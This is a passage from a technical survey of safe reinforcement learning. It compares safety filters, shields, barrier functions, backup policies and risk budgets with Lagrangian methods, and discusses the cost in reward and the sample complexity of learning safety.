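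The critic's risk estimate depends on which policy it evaluates. Suppose the risk threshold is 0.05 and the robot's task policy drives fast. A critic that evaluates this policy alone estimates the risk of "short" at 0.1, so the filter blocks "short" and the robot receives a reward of 6. If a recovery policy can take over in the passage and choose "slow", the risk of "short" is 0.02. The filter then permits "short", intervening only in the passage, and the robot receives a reward of 8.

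Sue and colleagues train the safety part with ordinary Q-learning and a special reward. At each step, the safety agent receives a number between 0 and 1 that grows with its distance from the unsafe region. If it enters the unsafe region at step $t$ of an episode, it instead receives

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}$$

The factor $\gamma^t$ makes the penalty grow as fast as discounting shrinks it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fixed penalty of 100 discounts to about 5 when it is 300 steps ahead, while the rewards along the way can add up to 95. A state from which a violation is unavoidable could therefore have a positive value. The growing penalty always subtracts 100 from the return measured from the start of the episode, which is more than the agent can collect before the violation.

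The exact safety value is therefore positive where the agent can stay safe and negative where a violation is unavoidable within the episode. The filter executes the task policy's action if that action's safety value is above a threshold, which is zero for exact values, and otherwise picks the action with the highest safety value. One step in the published proof is wrong, because it assumes that the reward is already negative when the agent enters a state where a violation is unavoidable but has not yet happened. The result still holds, because the later penalty exceeds all the positive rewards before it.

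The task and safety agents learn at the same time from the same runs but store their data separately. A designer can later attach the filter to a different task policy. The guarantee no longer applies when the values are learned, and Sue and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to make the filter more cautious. The growing penalty may also be hard to learn in long episodes, since it is about 2.3 million at step 1,000, while ordinary rewards are at most 1.

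### A backup policy that need not be certified

Filters based on control barrier functions replace a proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition described earlier. Suppose the car from the earlier example is 10 metres from the wall at 6 metres per second, so its safety value is −1. Its policy proposes to accelerate by 1 metre per second squared for a tenth of a second, which would raise the value to about −0.09. The condition allows a rise only to −0.9, so the filter makes the car brake at about 1.66 metres per second squared instead.

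When an action has several continuous controls, the filter finds the closest permitted action by solving an optimisation problem called a quadratic programme. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists feasibility and deadlock as open problems for such filters. The programme may be infeasible, meaning it has no solution, if the condition requires more braking than the car can produce. A robot can also deadlock in front of an obstacle because the closest safe action is always to stay where it is.

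*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* solves the feasibility problem with a backup policy. The designer first certifies a small base set of states in which a simple linear controller can keep the system safe for ever. The backup policy combines this controller with a learned safe-arrival policy, which steers the system towards the base set from outside. The filter treats a state as safe if the backup policy can reach the base set from it within a fixed time without a violation.

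For the car, the base set could be all states in which it is stopped short of the wall, and the backup policy could be full braking. From 6 metres per second, the car needs 3 seconds and 9 metres to stop. At this speed, the state 10 metres from the wall is in the safe set with a horizon of 3 seconds but not with a horizon of 2 seconds, even though the car could stop in time. A longer horizon enlarges the safe set but requires more computation.

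At each control step, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the backup policy from the current state and records the safety margin at a series of moments, together with the margin for reaching the base set at the end.
2. It calculates how the current action would change each margin. An action is admissible if no margin shrinks too quickly for its size.
3. It projects the task policy's proposal onto the admissible set, which means that it picks the closest action in the set.

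Each condition in step 2 is linear in the action, which keeps the quadratic programme easy to solve. The backup policy's action satisfies all the conditions, so the programme has a solution whenever the state is in the safe set.

The learned part of the backup policy needs no certification. If it brakes at only 1.5 metres per second squared, the car can no longer stop in time from the state 10 metres from the wall, and the filter excludes that state. A poor backup policy therefore makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. In the paper, this policy is trained to reach the base set safely and as soon as possible. For a simulated quadrotor flying under a ceiling, the learned policy recovered from 69.3% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 35.5% for a hand-designed one.

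The guarantee holds only if the model is exact, its dynamics are known and deterministic, and the system starts inside the safe set. It then covers any task policy, even an untrained one, because the filter rather than the policy enforces safety. The backup policy can make its mistakes in simulation. Adding two walls to the quadrotor's task raised the number of conditions from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

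### Learning a barrier for random dynamics

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with random transitions that the agent does not know in advance. They contrast their approach with shields that demand almost-sure safety and allow a violation with limited probability. Their barrier is a non-negative function $B$ of the state that has to meet three conditions:

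- It is at most $\eta$ at the start.
- It is at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, where $\nu > \eta$.
- It rises by at most $c$ per step on average, from any state.

A classical theorem by Kushner then limits the probability of entering an unsafe state within $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}$$

$B$ must reach at least $\nu$ before a run becomes unsafe, so if $B$ rises slowly on average, few runs become unsafe. The damage probability of a fixed policy is such a barrier. For "short, then slow", it is 0.02 at the start and 1 after damage, and its average change is zero, so the bound is exactly 0.02. For a less precise barrier, even a small average rise adds up over a long run. With $\nu = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, 200 steps add 0.2 to the bound.

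The agent fits the barrier $B$ to visited states labeled safe or unsafe. It estimates the average next barrier value after an action with a weighted sum of the barrier values at recorded next states. The weights depend on how similar the recorded states and actions are to the current ones. The agent adds a margin for estimation error, which halves when the amount of data quadruples. When the barrier indicates a violation, the agent fits a linear model to its last few transitions and takes the closest action whose predicted next state has a barrier value of at most $\nu$.

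The agent builds this filter while exploring, so it commits violations during training. Majumdar and colleagues reported between 24 and 105,113 of them, depending on the task. Their reported lower bounds on the probability of safety ranged from 0.572 to 0.972. The printed formula for $c$ takes a minimum over states, although the third condition has to hold in every state. A value of $c$ computed this way can be too small, which would make the bound too optimistic.

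### Looking half a second ahead

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps. Their method needs neither a certified base set nor an optimisation programme at every step. The critic learns from simulated runs, where the experimenters can label each state after seeing what happened next. Because falls become rare as the policy improves, the agent stores them in a separate memory and keeps training on them.

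Several critics with different starting weights make each prediction, and the filter relies on the more pessimistic ones. It approximates the safety condition as a single linear constraint $g^\top a \ge b$, where $g$ is the direction in which a change in the action improves predicted safety most. If the proposed action $a_0$ fails the constraint, the filter executes

$$a = a_0 + \frac{b - g^\top a_0}{\|g\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\, g$$

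where $\sigma$ measures how much the critics disagree and $\lambda_s$ is the price of relaxing the constraint. If they agree completely, the correction just satisfies the constraint. If $\sigma^2/\lambda_s$ equals $\|g\|^2$, the correction is only half as large. The filter therefore avoids large changes based on unreliable predictions, but it is also weakest in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need it most. The pessimistic prediction offsets this only partly, by making the filter intervene sooner.

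The best horizon in the simulations was 25 steps, or half a second. A horizon of 50 steps usually did worse because the critic was harder to train and the filter became too cautious. A critic with a fixed horizon also does not account for dangers beyond it, unlike a safety value that covers the whole future.

### When the agent executes an action it did not choose

A filter that replaces actions creates a credit assignment problem. If the robot chooses "fast" in the passage, the shield makes it execute "slow", and the run earns 8, the agent has to credit the 8 to either "fast" or "slow".

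| What the agent updates | Value of "fast" | Value of "slow" | What it then proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen action | 8 | 8 | Either |
| The executed action | Its starting value | 8 | "Fast" if its starting value is above 8 |
| The chosen action, minus 1 for each intervention | 7 | 8 | "Slow" |
| Permitted actions only | Unavailable | 8 | "Slow" |

When the learner updates its value estimate for the action it chose, even if the shield replaced that action, it treats the shield as part of the environment. If the shield is fixed and depends only on the current state and the proposed action, the agent still faces an MDP, so the usual convergence results apply. If the shield also remembers the past, the agent's state has to include that memory. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss which requirements a shield must meet to preserve the learner's convergence guarantees. If a filter keeps learning,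 the environment changes during training, so the usual convergence results no longer apply directly.

Even with a fixed shield, an agent that updates the value of the action it chose may never learn to avoid "fast". This is harmless while the shield stays in place, but if someone removes it, the robot may start driving fast. An intervention penalty prevents this but gives the designer another weight to set. Removing forbidden actions from the agent's choices in advance, as Assured Q-learning does, avoids the mismatch between chosen and executed actions but requires a finite list of actions.

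Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the policy according to how well its sampled actions turned out. If a filter replaces the sampled action, the outcome belongs to a different action, and the adjustment can go in the wrong direction. A differentiable filter addresses this by letting the algorithm calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains its task policy through the projection for this reason. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* claims that its differentiable shield has convergence guarantees that rejection-based shields lack in deep reinforcement learning.

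In the quadrotor experiments, adding the filter to a policy trained without it kept every run safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse than with a policy trained through the filter. When the experimenters trained a policy through the filter and then removed the filter, no run stayed safe, because the policy had learned to rely on it completely.

Projection causes this reliance. It maps many unsafe proposals to the same executed action, so the reward does not favor proposals inside the admissible set. Ju and colleagues add an anticipation loss, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered action. The policy then learns to propose the filtered action itself, so the filter intervenes less often and makes smaller corrections. Smaller corrections also make the filter's linear approximation more accurate.

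In *Certificated Actor-Critic*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) restrict the policy's updates instead of replacing its actions, because they argue that adjusting a trained policy can degrade its performance unpredictably. The agent first learns to be safe, using a reward based on a control barrier function, and then learns to reach its goal. In the second stage, each update moves the network's weights in the direction that most improves goal-reaching without lowering the estimated safety. The agent executes its own actions, so the credit problem does not arise, but nothing stops an unsafe action. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that finite steps and estimated gradients can still make the policy less safe, and suggest tightening the restriction to compensate.

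## Does separating safety from reward cost reward?

If the constraint allows no damage and the safety part is exact, an agent can learn safety without using the reward and still find the best constrained policy. If the constraint allows some expected damage, an agent whose safety part only blocks actions can lose most of its reward.

### When no damage is allowed

Castellano and colleagues point out that a policy is safe exactly when it never chooses an action barred by the optimal barrier. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for continuous states and actions. A policy that sometimes takes a barred action has a positive chance of reaching an infeasible state, from which no policy is certain to avoid damage.

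Barring these actions therefore removes only policies that break the constraint. The best safe policy remains available, whatever the reward is.

Oh and colleagues extend this to an agent that learns behind a safety filter. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that lead from state $s$ only to feasible states. A perfect filter $\phi$ always outputs an action from this set, and it leaves the agent's proposal unchanged if the proposal is already in the set. For any estimate $V$ of the value function,

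$$\max_{a}\left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]\right\}$$

The left side is the problem of an agent that treats the filter as part of its environment, and the right side is the problem of finding the best safe policy. The two sides are equal because every output of the filter is safe and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, each side gives a Bellman equation with a single solution, and the solutions are the same. So if a policy's return with the filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return. The choice of which safe action replaces an unsafe one does not affect the optimum, although it may affect how fast the agent learns.

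The theorem assumes, above all, a perfect filter. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, that the transitions and the filter do not change over time, and that every run starts in a feasible state. The learning algorithm must still meet its usual convergence conditions with the filter in place, such as trying enough different actions. Oh and colleagues present their proof as the first of its kind, but Assured Q-learning already had a similar guarantee for finitely many states and actions. Neither result gives a convergence rate for the reward values.

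### Why a positive limit needs more than a list

Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn. In each room it can take a safe action, which earns no reward, or a risky one, which does damage with probability 0.05. The risky action earns a reward of 1 in the first room and 3 in the second. Total expected damage must not exceed 0.05.

| Rooms where the robot takes the risk | Reward | Expected damage |
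|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First | 1 | 0.05 |
| Second | 3 | 0.05 |
| Both | 4 | 0.10 |

The best policy within the limit takes the risk only in the second room. A shield that applies one risk threshold everywhere cannot produce this policy. If the threshold is below 0.05, the shield blocks both risky actions and the robot earns 0. At 0.05 or above, it allows both, and a robot that maximises reward does twice the allowed damage.

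Penalizing damage by the same amount $\lambda$ in both rooms solves the problem. The risky action is then worth $1 - 0.05\lambda$ in the first room and $3 - 0.05\lambda$ in the second, so the robot takes only the second risk if $\lambda$ is between 20 and 60.

A designer could write a separate list for each room and permit the risky action only in the second. But choosing those lists requires knowing the rewards. If the rewards of the two rooms were swapped, the right lists would permit the risky action only in the first room, even though the transitions and the damage would stay the same.

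No list of permitted actions can describe exactly the policies that meet the limit. Taking either one of the two risky actions is acceptable, but taking both exceeds the limit. A list that allows both acceptable policies must include both actions, so it also allows the policy that takes both. This cannot happen with a limit of zero, because any combination of safe actions is safe.

### Adding the remaining risk to the state

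Counting damage, as the minimal budget does, doesn't fix the two-room example. With a budget of 0, the robot can't take either risk. With a budget of 1, it can take the first risk, and then the second if the first did no damage. Its expected damage is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, almost twice the limit.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead add the risk the agent may still take. Their constraint limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, which equals expected damage if damage ends the run. Let $q$ be the risk still allowed in state $s$. When the agent chooses an action $a$, it also assigns a risk level $\alpha(s')$ to every possible next state, subject to

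$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. In practice, a slightly higher estimate takes its place. For an unsafe state, $\beta$ is 1.

In the version of the two-room example where damage ends the run, the robot starts with an allowance of $q = 0.05$. Taking the first risk uses up the whole allowance, since 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so the robot must take the safe action in the second room. If it takes the safe action first, it still has 0.05 for the second room and can earn 3. The reward learner can therefore choose either of the two acceptable policies, but not the policy that takes both risks.

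The shield also lets the agent randomise between actions if their average risk is within the allowance. The warehouse robot can therefore mix "fast" and "slow" and earn the full 8.75 with a limit of 0.05, which it could not do under a fixed threshold.

A separate safety part can still work for a positive limit. The estimate of $\beta$ contains no reward, and the reward learner determines how the allowed risk is distributed, but the agent has to learn over a larger set of states and actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require a finite MDP whose safety-relevant transitions are known. They prove that the shield keeps the agent within the limit, and they state that the shielded agent's best return approaches the constrained optimum as the estimate of $\beta$ becomes exact. *ProSh* (2025) applies a similar risk budget without a model, but its theory covers deterministic environments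 and its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned backup critic.

### What an incomplete filter can cost

Perfect filters are rarely available for large systems. A filter that forbids some safe actions still prevents damage, and a theorem in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* shows when it also reduces reward. The paper's filter accepts an action only if a backup policy could still bring the system to safety afterward.

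Let $\Pi_b$ be the set of policies that choose only actions accepted by the filter for backup policy $b$, and let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ be the set of all safe policies. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in $\Pi_b$. The theorem has three parts:

1. Every policy in $\Pi_b$ is safe, so $\Pi_b \subseteq \Pi_{\text{safe}}$.
2. The learned policy $\pi^*$ is the best one that the backup policy certifies: $J(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} J(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi)$.
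3. If $\Pi_b$ contains an optimal safe policy, then $\pi^*$ is also optimal among all safe policies.

The first part follows from the filter's conditions, which keep the system in the region from which the backup policy can recover. The second follows from the definition of $\pi^*$ and the fact that a maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the full set. For the third, $\pi^*$ is at least as good as the optimal safe policy in $\Pi_b$, and it cannot be better because it is also safe. The theorem assumes that the agent starts in the certified region, that the filter enforces its conditions exactly and that training finds the best policy in $\Pi_b$.

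A filter can therefore be far from perfect without reducing reward, as long as it accepts every action of one optimal safe policy. Suppose the car's backup policy brakes at only 1.5 metres per second squared instead of 2. At 10 metres from the wall, it can stop the car from at most about 5.5 metres per second, whereas full braking can stop it from about 6.3. If the best safe policy passes this point at 6 metres per second, the weaker backup lowers reward. If that policy passes at 5, the car is inside the certified region and reward may be unaffected, but only if the filter also accepts how quickly the policy uses up its safety margin.

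A larger certified region doesn't always bring a higher return, because the extra states may be useless for the task. In the quadrotor experiment, a uniform grid over ten state variables was impractical, so the researchers chose the backup policy's training states from runs of an unconstrained policy on the same manoeuvre. The backup policy's training therefore depended on the task, even though it didn't use the task's reward.

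### How much performance conservative filters lose

The same experiments compared filters of different quality. A simulated vehicle had to follow a path that went outside its lane, and a quadrotor had to fly a loop that rose above a ceiling. The table gives the typical tracking error and the share of safe test runs, from ten training runs per method and 1,000 tests of each.

| Method | Lane: sideways error | Lane: safe runs | Loop: position error | Loop: safe runs |
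|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Filter with hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Filter with control barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic with a multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |

All three filters kept every run safe, but their errors differed by a factor of more than three in the lane task and six in the loop. The control barrier function used for the quadrotor could correct only its thrust, not its rotation, which helps explain the quadrotor's large error.

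Some sideways error is unavoidable because the path swings 2.5 metres to each side of the lane's centre, while the vehicle may go only 1.8 metres from it. Even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly up to the edge of the lane would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres over a full swing. The error with the learned backup was within 0.18 metres of this figure, while the error with the hand-designed one was 0.62 metres above it. The figure ignores the vehicle's steering limits, so the true loss is probably smaller in both cases. The reward also depends on speed error, though with much less weight, and this was larger with the learned backup than with the hand-designed one (0.80 against 0.43 metres per second).

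Oh and colleagues found that safety filters did not reduce return in two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a walled square. They trained two approximate filters. One used a learned safety value and allowed some violations. The other simulated a fallback policy before accepting each action and prevented all violations during task training. In the goal task, agents with either filter finished with about the same return as an unfiltered agent whose runs ended at the first violation. In the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter earned a higher return than the others.

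To produce this last result, the filter must have helped the agent learn, perhaps by keeping it away from unproductive collisions. It cannot have made a better optimum available, because the unfiltered agent could have followed the same safe policy. The filter's safety policy had also been trained for 2 million steps beforehand, while the comparison covered only 100,000 to 150,000 steps of task training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a filter can be reused across tasks than that filtering reduces the total experience needed.

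### Training behind the filter or adding it later

The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers agents that train with the filter in place. An agent that trains without it can lose reward when a filter is added later, even a perfect one. In the loading-yard example, a robot trained without a filter heads for the yard to collect the 12 for crossing the traffic lane. A perfect filter added afterward permits "yard" but blocks the crossing, so the robot earns 5 instead of the 6 it could have earned on the long route.

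On physical systems, a filter added after training can also cause chattering, in which the controller repeatedly outputs actions that would cross a limit and the filter corrects them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three remedies on a small quadrotor, in simulation and in flight. They filtered the agent's actions during training, penalised it for the squared size of each correction, and started runs only from states that the filter could certify. They report that these changes improved final performance, reduced chattering and made learning more efficient. With a perfect filter, the correction penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid the penalty by proposing safe actions itself.

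After training through the filter, the quadrotor performed 41% to 45% better, with velocity error falling from 1.12 to 0.63 metres per second. These figures compare the best of ten trained policies, selected for its tracking, with the unconstrained policy from which its training started. The selected policy therefore had extra training as well as a filter. The effect is in the same direction as in the yard example, but its size is uncertain.

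It is less clear how the agent should train with the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, from treating it as part of the policy, as in the quadrotor experiment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take the first approach for algorithms that learn only from their current policy's data. They require these algorithms to credit each outcome to the action the agent proposed.

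### The case for averages

A defender of Lagrangian methods can reply that many real requirements are averages, so a hard split imposes a stricter limit than the designer asked for. A delivery company that pays for scuffed parcels cares about its yearly bill, not whether a particular run is free of scuffs. A limit of 0.05 scuffs per run allows an average of 500 scuffs over 10,000 runs through the two rooms. Over those runs, a robot with the right penalty on damage earns a total reward of 30,000, while a robot that must rule out all damage earns nothing.

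This is a good reason to choose a different constraint, but it does not show that separation itself reduces reward. The warehouse robot's best return falls from 8.75 to 6 when its limit drops from 0.05 to zero. An ideal Lagrangian method would lose the same 2.75, because no policy that avoids all damage earns more than 6.

Oh and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost still permits rare catastrophic failures in single runs. Whether that matters depends on the damage. The company can make up for a scuffed parcel with careful runs later, but not for an injured person. When a limit on average damage is the right requirement, a penalty for damage is simpler, though a risk budget can achieve the same return if the agent models the risks well enough.

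The quadrotor and lane experiments do not test Lagrangian methods on such requirements. The researchers set the multiplier method's cost limit to zero, where Slater's condition fails and the usual duality theorem does not apply. The method's poor safety record in the table is therefore evidence only about strict limits.

### An experiment to settle the dispute

Neither Oh and colleagues nor *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* measured how far their agents fell short of the best possible constrained return. A decisive experiment would use a task small enough to calculate that return exactly, for a limit of zero and for several positive limits. It would compare five agents:

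- one trained behind an exact filter,
- one with the same filter added after training,
- one trained behind a filter that also forbids a known share of the safe actions,
- one with a risk budget in its state,
- one with a Lagrange multiplier.

All five would use the same learning algorithm and the same total number of steps, including the steps for learning the safety part. At a limit of zero, separation would reduce reward in practice if the agent trained behind the exact filter remained further from the optimum than the Lagrangian agent at an equal rate of violations. At a positive limit, if the agent with the risk budget matched the Lagrangian agent, the losses of ordinary shields would come from their fixed lists of actions. If it fell short even with an exact estimate of $\beta$, the larger state space would be the likely cause.

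## Is safety easier to learn than optimal behaviour?

An agent that separates safety from reward may need extra steps to learn the safety part from experience. Castellano and colleagues argue that it needs few. In their view, finding the safe actions is a different and easier problem than finding the best ones, because each action is either safe or unsafe.

### Two bounds for one example

Their argument compares two bounds for a learner that can try any state-action pair on demand. On average, the barrier learner finds every unsafe pair within

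$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|S||A|+1\right)$$

trials, where $L$ is the lag before damage can appear and $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any transition or damage that can occur. Finding a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best takes on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

trials. Suppose a task has 1,000 state-action pairs, a lag of 5, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Returns are then at most 100, and $\epsilon = 0.1$ means that the policy may fall short by 0.1% of that maximum.

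| Smallest probability $\rho$ | Barrier bound | Rate for a near-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 400 billion | 100 billion |

The barrier has the lower figure unless the rarest event is less likely than about 1 in 2.4 million. This threshold depends heavily on $\epsilon$. If the policy may fall short by 1% of the maximum return, its figure drops to 1 billion, and the barrier loses its advantage once the rarest event is less likely than about 1 in 24,000.

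Neither figure predicts how long learning will take in a particular task. Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose, and the warehouse robot needed about a quarter of the trials the bound allows. The rate for a near-optimal policy omits constant factors and a logarithm, and the logarithm alone would multiply it by about 18 at 99% confidence. The rate also describes the hardest tasks of a given size, and many tasks are easier. The comparison is therefore convincing when the figures differ by a factor of 25,000, as in the first row, but not when they differ by a factor of four, as in the last row.

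The method for learning minimal budgets has a smaller bound on the number of trials than the barrier learner. It calculates delayed consequences from recorded transitions, so the lag does not add trials. If the 1,000 state-action pairs come from 100 states and 10 actions, the method needs about 1.7 million trials for 99% confidence when $\rho$ is 0.01, compared with 23 million for the barrier learner.

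### Detecting an event and estimating its frequency

Castellano and colleagues say the difference arises because detecting a transition is easier than estimating its probability. If an action does damage once in 100 uses on average, about 300 uses are enough to observe damage at least once with 95% confidence. Estimating the probability of damage to within 10% of its true value takes about 38,000 uses at the same confidence.

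Safety is harder to learn than near-optimal behaviour when damage is rare, because rare damage hardly affects the average return. In the example, missing a transition with a probability of 1 in 10 million changes the value of a policy by at most about 0.001, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.1 can ignore it. Under an almost-sure constraint, however, the same transition can determine whether an action is allowed. Until the damage occurs, the agent's data look the same as data from a safe action, so any learner that relies on experience alone must wait a long time to tell the two apart.

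### Limits on expected cost

Under a limit on expected cost, the agent has to estimate frequencies, so it loses the advantage of detection. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, analyse two versions of this problem, again for a learner that can try any pair on demand. In both, the policy's reward value must be within $\epsilon$ of the constrained optimum. Under relaxed feasibility, its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. Ignoring logarithms, the rates are

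$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

The slack $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which a policy can stay below the limit. The relaxed rate is the same as for a task with no constraint. The strict rate is higher, and Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case.

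The strict rate is higher because the agent has to aim below the limit to allow for errors in its cost estimate. It can lower its expected cost by $\Delta$ by following the most cautious policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of its runs. This gives up at most $\Delta/\zeta$ of the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$. To lose no more than $\epsilon$, the agent needs a margin of at most

$$\Delta = \epsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$$

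and it has to estimate cost about this accurately. The less slack there is, the more reward the same margin can cost. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which produces the extra factor in the strict rate.

The next table applies the strict rate to the example with 1,000 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The relaxed rate is 100 billion in every row.

| Slack $\zeta$ | Permitted cost error | Best policy within the limit | Any policy within the limit |
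|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 trillion | 1 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 100,000 trillion | 100 billion |

The last column is for an agent that ignores reward and only minimises cost. Its policy meets the limit if its error is smaller than the slack, and getting the error that low takes on the order of $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ samples. Finding one acceptable policy is therefore much easier than finding the best one, even under a limit on expected cost. But this agent learns only one policy, whereas a barrier describes all the safe ones.

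When the limit is zero, no policy has any slack and the strict rate is infinite. The barrier bound stays finite because it depends on how rare damage is rather than on slack.

Most agents can't try any state-action pair on demand, because they must first reach the state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that this need not make the problem much harder. For episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs on the order of $|S||A|H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes under relaxed feasibility and $|S||A|H^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ under strict feasibility. The factor $1/\zeta^2$ also appears in the bound for strict feasibility in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which measures reward and cost per step over the long run.

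### Damage done while learning

Learning can cause harm even when it needs few samples. An agent that learns a barrier from scratch may do damage once with each state-action pair, or up to 1,000 times in the example. Methods that learn reward and safety jointly have a similar problem. The guarantee in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, applies only after learning has converged.

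The agent needs outside information to do better. One possible source is a policy that is already known to be safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use such a policy to keep expected cost within its limit in every training episode, with high probability. Suppose the warehouse robot may do 0.05 expected damage per run and its engineers know that "short, then slow" does 0.02. The algorithm works as follows:

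1. The robot drives slowly and records what happens. It adds a margin for uncertainty to its damage estimate, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate.
2. Once the estimate for "short, then slow", including the margin, is below 0.035, halfway between 0.02 and the limit, the robot may try other policies.
3. In each later episode, it considers only policies whose damage estimate plus margin is at most 0.05. Among these, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate, which favours actions it has rarely tried.

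The main term in the bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the known policy's margin below the limit, which is 0.03 here. The method can't start if the limit is zero. "Zero violation" refers to expected damage, so the robot can still have accidents during training.

If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its safety cost is, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. Cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones in this total. The constant is also very large. With 100 states, 10 actions, episodes of 100 steps and a safety margin of 10, it exceeds the largest total violation possible in the first 10 trillion episodes, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

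In a simulator, the agent can learn from failures without causing real damage. Since a barrier depends only on which transitions are possible, the designer can also make rare failures common in the simulator. If a brake failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million on the road and 1 in 100 in the simulator, the barrier is the same but the bound falls from 400 billion trials to 4 million. Changing the probabilities would distort the reward values, so the agent would have to learn those separately. The designer also has to know that brakes can fail, since the agent cannot learn about a failure that the simulator leaves out.

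*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), which studies lane changing, warns that differences between the source and target tasks can make transferred knowledge harmful. Adapting to the target task also brings safety risks, so in its method a teacher intervenes when the learner's behaviour becomes unsafe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compared a safety critic trained in advance with one that learned during the task. In a driving task, the critic trained in advance kept violations near zero. With the critic that learned during the task, total violations were 87% and 83% lower than for the two baselines that also solved the task consistently. Training the critic in advance was therefore necessary to avoid nearly all violations, but not to achieve most of the reduction.

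An agent can also learn its safety values from recorded data instead of new accidents, as the offline methods described earlier do. But logs from careful operators contain few accidents. If a log contains only five uses of "fast", there is a 59% chance that none of them did damage, and a barrier learned from the log would then permit "fast". A designer can instead forbid every action with too few records, but this also rules out safe actions that operators rarely chose. An agent can also imitate recorded demonstrations to obtain the safe starting policy that Liu, Zhou and colleagues require.

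### Using the safety part again

The bounds suggest that reusing a finished barrier for a new task saves little data. In the example, the agent would avoid repeating 4 million trials but might still need 100 billion to learn the new task. The larger benefit is avoiding the damage that relearning the barrier would cause.

Reusing the whole model of the environment saves more data. In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021), the agent explores once without any reward, then uses the stored data to plan for constrained tasks. It chooses weights for the reward and cost signals, plans the best policy for those weights, runs that policy for one episode and adjusts the weights based on the result. After many rounds, it returns a random mixture of the policies. For $d$ constraints, the method needs on the order of $\min(d,|S|)\,H^4|S||A|/\epsilon^2$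 episodes. Unlike a barrier, the stored data can be reused for new constraints. But the agent explores without any safety limit, and its final policy may exceed the constraint by up to $\epsilon$.

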